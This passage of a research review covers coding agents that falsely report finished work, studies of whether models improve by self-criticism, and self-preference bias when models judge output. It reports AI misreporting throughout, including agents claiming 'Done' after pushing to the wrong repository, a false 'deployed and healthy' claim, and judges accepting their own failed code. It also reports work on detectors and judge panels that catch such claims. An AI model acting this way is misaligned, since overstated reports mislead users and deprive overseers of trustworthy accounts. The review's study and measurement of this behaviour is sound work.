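|---|---|---|
| It overstates what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
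| It misreports an observation, such as a count or a test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gives a false or unsupported technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credits real work to the wrong place or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims belong to more than one type. The sample illustrates what false or unsupported claims look like, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because every case in it contains one.

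In many false reports of completion, the agent had done real work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the successful health check was for the previous version. The tests and the health check did not expose these mistakes because they did not check whether the new work had arrived where the user wanted it.

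Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

To estimate how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. After excluding sessions without a suitable report, they found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the remaining 435 reports (37.24 percent). This is the closest of these results to a base rate for ordinary coding work. It isn't the rate of premature completion, because it would also count a report that correctly announces a finished task but miscounts the changed files. The sample covers only the developers, agents and period in that collection.

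A harness can check such claims because the log often already contains the evidence. The researchers built a detector, FaithDetector, that gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding log and a list of things to check, such as whether a test covered the version that the report describes. It caught 87.0 percent of the false claims, and 90.9 percent of the claims it flagged were false. When the same model was given the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7 percent, and 78.8 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The detector was sometimes too strict, as when it rejected a claim that `npm install` had created a file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

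### An honest report on work that fails

*AgentSWE*, the benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted claims of completion in 9 of 61 reports (15 percent): 6 of 42 on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents the builders had tried to improve. None of the reports that admitted a partial failure conflicted with the records.

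Yet most of the finished agents worked badly. The agents built from scratch had a median score of 3.4 out of 100 on cases that the builders hadn't seen. In eleven runs, the builder had reached at least 90 on the practice cases, but the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder in this position can truthfully report that its agent passes every case it tried. Comparing the report with the log wouldn't reveal the problem, because the builder never ran the cases that its agent fails.

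The delivered agents also made false claims when they ran. Among 33 agents that builders had extended with new features, 13 reported results that conflicted with their own logs or stored data. One declared its run complete after leaving four of the five required kinds of output empty. AI agents labelled these failures and the researchers reviewed the labels, so the counts depend partly on a model's judgement.

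The studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Result | How the sample was chosen | What the result can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% of misaligned episodes involve false self-reports | Problems that developers raised | The mix of problems, not a base rate |
| Yang and colleagues, challenged claims | 69.3% overstate success | False claims that agents admitted | The mix of false claims, not a base rate |
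| Yang and colleagues, random reports | 37.24% contain a false or unsupported claim | Random coding sessions | A base rate for reports in SWE-chat |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% of incomplete reviews mislead | Tasks designed to bring out the behaviour | A rate for these five tasks |
| *AgentSWE* | 15% of final reports make a contradicted claim of completion | Builders' reports on difficult tasks | A rate for this benchmark |

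### What developers of the models measure

AI companies have begun to track the problem in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges in the cards that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from sub-agents without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

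One possible cause is training in which graders reward attempts that look successful. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3. As a remedy, it trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading responses in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Those tasks were possible but tedious, so a model that has learned to admit it can't do something may still not admit it skipped part of the work.

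## Whether models improve their work by criticising it themselves

An agent that wrongly reports that it has finished may find the mistake if the harness prompts it to check its work. Usually, the model produces a result, then repeatedly criticises and revises it until something ends the loop. Researchers have used "self-correction" for three versions of this loop, which differ in what information the model receives between attempts.

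| Version | What the model learns between attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism with no new information | Nothing beyond its own earlier text | The model rereads the CSV importer's code and looks for mistakes |
| Criticism informed by tools or tests | What happened when something outside the model ran | The model sees that the file took 41 seconds to load |
| Revision guided by the correct answer | Whether its answer is right | The harness compares an answer with the answer key and asks again only if they differ |

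A benchmark has an answer key, which users don't normally have, because someone who knew the answer wouldn't need the model. The distinction is less clear for software. The importer's success criterion can also be used to show the model that an attempt has failed, and the user does have that check. But an experiment that uses a benchmark's hidden tests for this purpose gives the agent help that it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

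### The gains claimed in 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same model for all three jobs, with a separate prompt for each:

1. The model writes a first version.
2. It writes feedback that points to a specific fault and suggests a change.
3. The loop ends if the feedback contains an agreed stop signal, or after at most four rounds.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new version, with all earlier versions and feedback in view, and returns to step 2.

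In one example, the first version of a program adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. In its feedback, the model calls this slow and suggests the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which it uses in the next version.

Across seven tasks and three models, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains varied widely between tasks, as the results for GPT-4 show.

| Task | Measure | First version | After Self-Refine |
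|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preference between the two versions | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required words | Coverage of the words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School maths | Share solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Maths scores barely improved because the feedback rarely found errors. About a quarter of ChatGPT's maths answers were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the problems, so it must have passed at least three quarters of the wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

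Reflexion, which Deng later compared with Goal-Autopilot, has the model write a note after each failed attempt about what went wrong and read it before trying again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. On HotpotQA the system improved results by 20 points, but there the harness compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the questions it had failed.

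For programming, the agent wrote its own tests. Shinn and colleagues measured the tests' effect on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent, and the full system solved 68 percent. With reflection but no tests, the score fell to 52 percent because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already correct, so it broke working programs. Each score differs from that of GPT-4 alone by only four problems, but both differences are consistent with the maths result.

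### How an answer key inflates the result

Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) repeated such experiments with and without the answer key. The harness used the key to stop as soon as an answer was right, but without it the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

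| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, with the key | Two revisions, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key inflates the result because the model only revises wrong answers. Accuracy therefore rises by the share of answers the model corrects and cannot fall. In ordinary use, the share it changes from right to wrong must be subtracted from that gain.

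Random guessing would also look like self-correction under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if the first answer is wrong, two random guesses among the other four will include the right one half the time. Guessing would therefore raise accuracy from 75.8 percent to 87.9 percent, almost as high as GPT-3.5's 89.7 percent. Without the answer key, the request to find problems seems to have led GPT-3.5 to switch to other plausible options.

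Huang and colleagues found another reason that reported gains from self-correction can be inflated. In *Self-Refine*'s task of writing a sentence with required words, the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put clear instructions in the first prompt, ChatGPT included 81.8 percent of the required words on its first attempt, up from 44.0 percent with the original prompt. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

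A fair test of self-correction also compares it with other ways of using the extra model calls. Taking the majority vote of three independent answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7 to 82.5 percent, while two rounds of self-correction took five calls and lowered accuracy.

### Which experiments were fair

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied these objections to the wider literature up to May 2024. It counted a comparison as fair only if the first answer was the best the model could give with the information available for the revision. Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment did not meet this standard because it used the true answers. *Self-Refine* did not meet it because some of its prompts for the first answers were weak or contained wrong examples. Nor did a system that searched the web only while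 revising, since it could have searched before answering.

In Reflexion's programming and game experiments, the feedback came from running code or acting in the game, so it was not available until the model had made a first attempt. Today's coding agents run code throughout their work, so it is harder to say which version counts as the first answer.

Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence in the fair experiments that prompting a model to criticise its own work improves that work on general tasks. Self-criticism did help when reliable outside feedback was available, after large-scale training for the purpose, and on a few tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check. The difficulty was in the criticism, since models could usually correct their work once they had reliable feedback.

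### Models trained to reason at length

The models in those studies came before the current reasoning models, which companies train using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning and often pause to re-examine them.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models improve their answers by re-examining them. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. Another model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. Over 90 percent of the passages after the first such answer confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

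A model should confirm an answer that is right, so the 90 percent figure alone doesn't show that checking fails. The method also misses mistakes that a model notices before its first answer. Still, in an experiment with two smaller models, training on examples with more re-examination mainly improved first answers. Of a gain of about 4 points, 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

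A change of approach partway through the reasoning is also a poor sign of self-correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and examined over a million of their solutions. About 6 percent contained such a change, and accuracy was usually lower in those solutions, perhaps because models change course more often on hard problems. Prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain did improve accuracy, by 8.4 points on one maths test. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

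Models can also be trained directly to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and their reasoning was much shorter.

### Counting answers fixed and broken

An average gain doesn't show how many correct answers became wrong on revision. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which requires setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. *REIN* (2026) reports similar counts for a method that combines reflection with the option not to answer.

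| Model or method | Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 42 of 57 | 0 of 177 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 34 of 50 | 1 of 184 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 7 of 7 | 0 of 227 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 22 of 178 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 30 of 173 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 17 of 106 | 15 of 55 |
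| REIN | Reasoning | 82 of 747 | 22 of 2,454 |

The counts in the first six rows are calculated from the percentages that Stav and colleagues published. On SAT, the models fixed most of their mistakes and kept almost all their right answers. On the exam questions, Claude Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and ended with only five more right answers than it started with. Its second answers look more like new guesses than corrections.

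These results update the 2023 conclusion by showing that self-correction without feedback now helps on some tasks. But the SAT gain may come partly from the prompts, since the second told the model to go through the clauses one by one, while the first only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. The study also didn't test whether using the extra call for a fresh attempt would have worked better.

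REIN made less than 1 percent of correct drafts wrong, but it left 89 percent of wrong drafts uncorrected. Accuracy rose from 76.7 to 78.5 percent. In 262 cases the system gave no real answer, mostly after a poor draft, which at least gives the user a warning.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

A coding agent can get new information by writing a test and running it. The run shows what the code does, but the expected result still comes from the model.

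Such tests pass some wrong programs and fail some right ones. Among the Python programs that passed Reflexion's own tests, 1.4 percent were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP, another set of short problems. The higher error rate on MBPP may explain why Reflexion scored lower there than GPT-4 alone, 77 percent against 80 percent. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59 percent were right. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) also found, on both benchmarks, that programs that failed such tests were more often right than wrong. This can happen even with fairly good tests if most programs are right to begin with, and each false failure may lead the agent to change working code.

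*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied larger tasks, 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8 percent of the issues and wrote new test files for 2.4 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4 percent and wrote new test files for 97.6 percent. The researchers then told two models to write new test files and two others not to.

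| Model | New instruction | Issues solved | Newly solved | No longer solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | 27 | 27 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | 17 | 22 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | 43 | 56 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | 48 | 57 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved is statistically significant. The agents attempted each issue only once per instruction, so many of the individual gains and losses may be due to chance. They could still run the project's existing tests, and they didn't always follow the instruction. The experiment therefore shows only that extra test files made little measurable difference here, not that testing is useless. Kimi's true success rate may still have fallen by as much as 6.4 points.

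The contents of the files help explain this. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a value automatically. For solved issues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per issue. The agents mostly used the files to see what the code did, and the model then judged the output by reading it. A file that only prints values exits with code 0 whatever the values are, so a harness that counts exit code 0 as a pass checks only that the code didn't crash.

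### When checking is easier than producing

The case for self-criticism assumes that recognising a good answer is easier than finding one. Solving a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits haven't changed. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the argument to reasoning. A model solving a problem has to find a chain of valid steps from the question to the answer, while a checker only has to confirm each step in a chain it already has.

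A theorem in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports part of this. It concerns models that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Such a model can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones even if its chance of producing a right answer rises by no more than a fixed factor. For example, if it starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, it could learn to recognise such routes and still almost never produce one.

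The theorem shows that a model's ability to check an answer can differ from its ability to produce one, but it does not show that a given model checks well. The advantage of checking also depends on whether the model has a complete rule for what counts as correct and can apply it without the knowledge it lacked when it first answered.

| Task | What a checker has to do | Is checking easier? |
|---|---|---|
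| Sudoku | Inspect 27 groups of digits | Yes |
| A proof in a formal language | Apply fixed rules to each step | Yes |
| A list of politicians born in New York | Look at each name, and notice missing ones | Yes for each name, but not for missing ones |
| A factual question with no sources | Know the fact | Often not |
| A fix in a large program | Know what the user wants and what else uses the code | Not always |

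The evidence on facts is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. It argues that models are better at checking facts than at producing them, but that this advantage can disappear for facts that appear often in the training data. It also cites tasks on which models produce good answers more reliably than they check them.

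A change to a shared function may take seconds to write, but confirming that it breaks nothing means checking all the code that calls the function.

Stav and colleagues found that, across 23 kinds of reasoning problem, self-correction helped more on those that were easier to verify. This is only rough evidence, because two language models rated how easy each kind was to verify. A short program can check a Sudoku grid or a SAT assignment without error, so the finding also suggests that self-criticism works best on tasks where an agent has the least need for it.

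When no program can check the work, the same gap in a model's knowledge can cause both an error and the failure to notice it. Suppose the CSV importer has to read the date 03/04/2026, and the user's files put the day first. A model that assumes the month comes first writes code that stores 4 March and a test that expects 4 March. The test passes, and rereading the code doesn't reveal the error because the model makes the same assumption again.

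A self-written test can still catch a slip, such as code that stores the wrong year, because the result differs from what the model intended. Only evidence from another source can reveal the wrong assumption. A real file would probably contain a date such as 25/04/2026, and the import would fail because there is no month 25.

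## Whether models favour their own output when they judge

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. If models have this tendency, an agent that judges its own work will accept more mistakes than an equally capable separate judge would. A model that overlooks the same wrong assumption when writing code and again when reviewing it isn't necessarily showing self-preference, because it might have overlooked that mistake in anyone's code.

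### Why a high rating proves nothing

Suppose model A reviews 100 CSV importers that it wrote and 100 that model B wrote, with no labels showing which model wrote each one. Tests hidden from model A then show which importers work.

| | Written by model A | Written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working importers | 80 | 50 |
| Working importers that A approves | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Faulty importers | 20 | 50 |
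| Faulty importers that A approves | 4 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| All importers that A approves | 76 | 55 |

Model A approves far more of its own importers than of model B's, but only because more of them work. Its approval rate for working importers is the same whoever wrote them, and so is its rate for faulty ones. If it had instead approved 10 of its own 20 faulty importers, its false acceptance rate would be 50 percent on its own work and 20 percent on model B's, making it 2.5 times as likely to accept a faulty importer of its own.

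This ratio of false acceptance rates is a much better measure than the ratings, but it can still be misleading. A better programmer tends to make subtler mistakes, so model A's faulty importers may be harder for any judge to catch. A fair comparison needs faulty results that are equally hard to judge.

### Three early explanations

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare news summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models could recognise their own text and favoured it, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) strengthened both the recognition and the bias. The researchers concluded that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it.

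Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed familiarity as an alternative explanation. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore favour its own, even without recognising it.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out a third possibility, that a model may appear to favour its own output because it writes in a style it considers good and favours that style when it judges. Hiding the author would help if recognition causes the bias, but not if the judge likes the style.

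### Correcting for hard questions

In early studies, a judge's uncertainty could also look like self-preference. A judge's own answer is most likely to be wrong on a question that is hard for it, and its vote on that question may be close to a guess. If so, it will often vote for its own wrong answer by chance.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by giving the judge other models' wrong answers to the same questions:

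1. They took a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's.
2. They recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer.
3. They replaced that answer with a third model's answer, also worse than the competitor's, and recorded the probability again.
4. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

The correction reverses the pattern for the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. A panel of three other models decided which answer was better.

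| Judge | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random and treated other models' wrong answers the same way as its own, although it looks the most biased on the uncorrected measure. The largest model voted for its own worse answers least often, but the probability that it would do so fell by more than half when another model had written the answer.

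Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. The bias was zero or negative in 44 percent of the experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, but its abstract applies that figure to the results that remained significant, so the two earlier figures are safer to rely on. The correction matches answers only by whether they lost, although one wrong answer can be more convincing than another.

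### Twelve judges and criteria that a program can check

In those experiments, a judge chose between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies a task closer to a stop decision, in which the judge sees one result and one criterion and decides whether the result meets it.

Twelve models from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5) each produced output for three benchmarks and judged the output of all twelve. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as using no commas. For LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems, the researchers turned each of 5,685 unit tests into a criterion. The judge had to predict from the code whether it would pass the test, and running the test showed whether the judge was right. HealthBench consists of medical conversations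 with 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective.

The researchers measured self-preference with the harmful self-preference propensity ratio, or HSPP ratio:

HSPP ratio = (false acceptance rate on the judge's own results) / (average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' results)

The second rate excludes models from the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives results for seven of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

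| Judge | Own failed tests that it marked as passed | Average rate for unrelated models | HSPP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 532 of 1,849 (28.8%) | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,300 of 2,905 (79.2%) | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,172 of 1,962 (59.7%) | 61.5% | 0.97 |
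| Qwen3 235B | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1, so objective criteria don't prevent the bias. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 hardly ever accepted other models' failures. Llama 4 Scout has a much lower ratio, but it accepted about twice as large a share of its own failures as GPT-5 did.

The results on the other benchmarks were weaker. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 there is based on seven false acceptances. On HealthBench, six judges were reliably easier on their own results and four, including both Llama models, were reliably harder. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, after the researchers allowed for its general leniency. HealthBench has no objective answers, though, so the researchers used the majority vote of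 five judges as the reference.

Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's failures were harder to spot on average, but this explained only part of the ratio. On tests that both models failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to accept its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to accept its own as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, and the 95 percent intervals are about 3 to 13 and 6 to 39, respectively. The researchers also grouped solutions by difficulty. Among the five groups in which GPT-5 had failed tests, its ratio was above 7 in four and zero in the easiest of the five, where it accepted none of its own failures.

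The ratio doesn't show why GPT-5 accepted these failures. It may have misread a problem the same way when it wrote the code and when it judged it, as with the importer's date format. In that case, it would have accepted its own failure without recognising the code as its own.

### Family, length, familiarity and recognition

A shared misunderstanding should also make a judge more lenient toward similar models. Pombal and colleagues found this leniency on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to accept a failure by GPT-oss-120B, the other model in its family, as one by an unrelated model. By the same measure, GPT-oss-120B was 9.0 times as likely to accept GPT-5's failures and 6.0 times as likely to accept its own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio was 1.7 for both its own failures and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The family effect was smaller on the other benchmarks, but using a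 second model from the same family as the judge may still do little to reduce self-preference. This matters for designs like Claude Code's goal command, where a smaller model evaluates the work, if both models are Claude models.

Length made a large difference for code. The combined ratio for all judges was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own solutions and 5.3 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are probably harder to judge. On HealthBench the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no steady trend.

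To test whether familiarity explains the bias, the researchers used perplexity to measure how predictable each text was to the nine judges with open weights. If familiarity explained all of the bias, the ratio should be about 1 among texts equally predictable to the judge. In the most predictable quarter of texts, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain all of the bias on code, though it may explain most of it elsewhere. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own texts for reliable figures.

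Recognition was more clearly linked to judges favouring their own output. The same nine judges also labelled each result as their own or not. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those that they didn't. On IFEval the two figures were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. This is still a correlation, since a judge may label code as its own because it takes the approach the judge would have taken, and accept it for the same reason.

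### Comparing judges with people

When quality is a matter of taste, no test can show which answer is better, so *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, human annotators chose the better response, or a tie, on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

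The measure first subtracts the rate at which people prefer a model's responses from the rate at which a related judge prefers them. If people prefer the responses 50 percent of the time and the judge prefers them 60 percent of the time, the judge's excess is 10 points. The measure then subtracts the average excess of six unrelated judges for the same responses, which probably reflects something that people don't value as much, such as length. If that average is 4 points, the remaining 6 count as self-preference. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever response comes first.

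| Judge | Who wrote the response | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 points |

Nine of the twelve pairings had a bias of between 5.2 and 11.0 points towards the related model. A model judged its own responses in only two of the twelve, and those two results point in opposite directions. So *PRIMEAPE* provides better evidence of bias towards the judge's model family than towards the judge itself. The bias was largest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and smallest for safety (1.7 points). One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the label, so some of the gap between model judges and people may reflect individual taste.

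### What a model's name does

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested whether models associate their own names with good words, not whether they favour their own output when they judge. Lehr and colleagues gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each word. In the public chat services, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own name with good words and the rival's with bad ones 87 to 98 percent of the time.

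The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, where no instruction told it which model it was. The preference returned when they added one line telling it that it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, the model favoured that name almost every time.

In another experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. Each description mentioned a model, such as the one that powered the software. In 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher ratings to the option linked to the model they had been told they were, usually by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

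These experiments show that a name can shift a judgement, which is a good reason for a harness not to tell the judge which model produced the result. They didn't test whether models favour their own work, because no model judged anything it had written. Removing the name won't remove all self-preference, because Pombal and colleagues found it with prompts that didn't name the author.

### Hiding the author, changing the judge and pooling judges

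Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising a text reduces the bias. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. Each model then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, judges that labelled an answer as their own were much more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.63).

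The researchers then had another model replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their answers less often and chose the competitor's correct answer more often. The same replacements had less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality doesn't explain the change.

A more thorough disguise made the bias worse. Each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once the styles match. Rewording can't remove that preference unless it also changes what the answer says.

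The researchers also rewrote code solutions by two Llama models in a different style, making sure the new versions gave the same test results. The judges again recognised their own work less often and judged it more accurately. A harness could rewrite code this way before a model judges it, but the rewriting could introduce mistakes, so the harness would have to rerun the tests.

The benefit may be limited to certain models. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to the same kind of reading questions, the apparent bias of Llama 4 Scout fell from 35.3 to 6.5 points, and those of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fell below zero. The two smaller models may have had no self-preference.

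A judge from another model family avoids favouring the family of the model that wrote the work, but it may miss the same errors as that model. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges from the same family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families did. The reviewing models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident about other models' patches as well as their own.

Judges can also vote as a panel. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest judge in each model family, took its majority verdict, and calculated how much more often the panel accepted one member's failures than those of unrelated models.

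| Whose failed tests on LiveCodeBench | Ratio when that model judges alone | Ratio when five judges vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Voting reduced four of the five ratios, and the change for Qwen3 235B could be due to chance. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges had to accept a failure for it to pass. GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.2 is therefore probably due more to its mistakes being hard to spot than to GPT-5 favouring its own output. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

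Voting can't correct mistakes that the judges share. In 8.9 percent of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges unanimously chose a verdict that people rejected. Their majority vote also agreed with people slightly less than the best single judge did, even though running five judges costs more than running one.

Giving the judge more time to reason doesn't seem to reduce the bias either. When the researchers set a reasoning level for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, its share of correct verdicts rose from 84 to 92 percent, but its HSPP ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

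### When the only question is whether the work is good enough

When a model compares two of its own attempts, self-preference may cancel out because both attempts receive the same bonus. A stop decision involves only one attempt, so the bonus remains. If a judge scores results out of 100, adds 4 points to its own work and stops the loop at 80, then work that deserves 76 will pass.

Judging a result with no other to compare it to also has an advantage. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two results than when it assessed one against criteria. Perhaps seeing both makes it easier for the judge to recognise its own. Head-to-head tests may therefore exaggerate how much self-preference affects an agent loop.

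How much the bias matters depends on how many wrong results the judge accepts in general. Suppose an agent produces 60 correct and 40 wrong results, and each judge below passes 54 of the correct ones.

| Judge | False acceptance rate on unrelated models' work | HSPP ratio | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no self-preference | 10% | 1 | 4 | 7% |
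| Strict, strong self-preference | 10% | 2 | 8 | 13% |
| Lenient, no self-preference | 50% | 1 | 20 | 27% |

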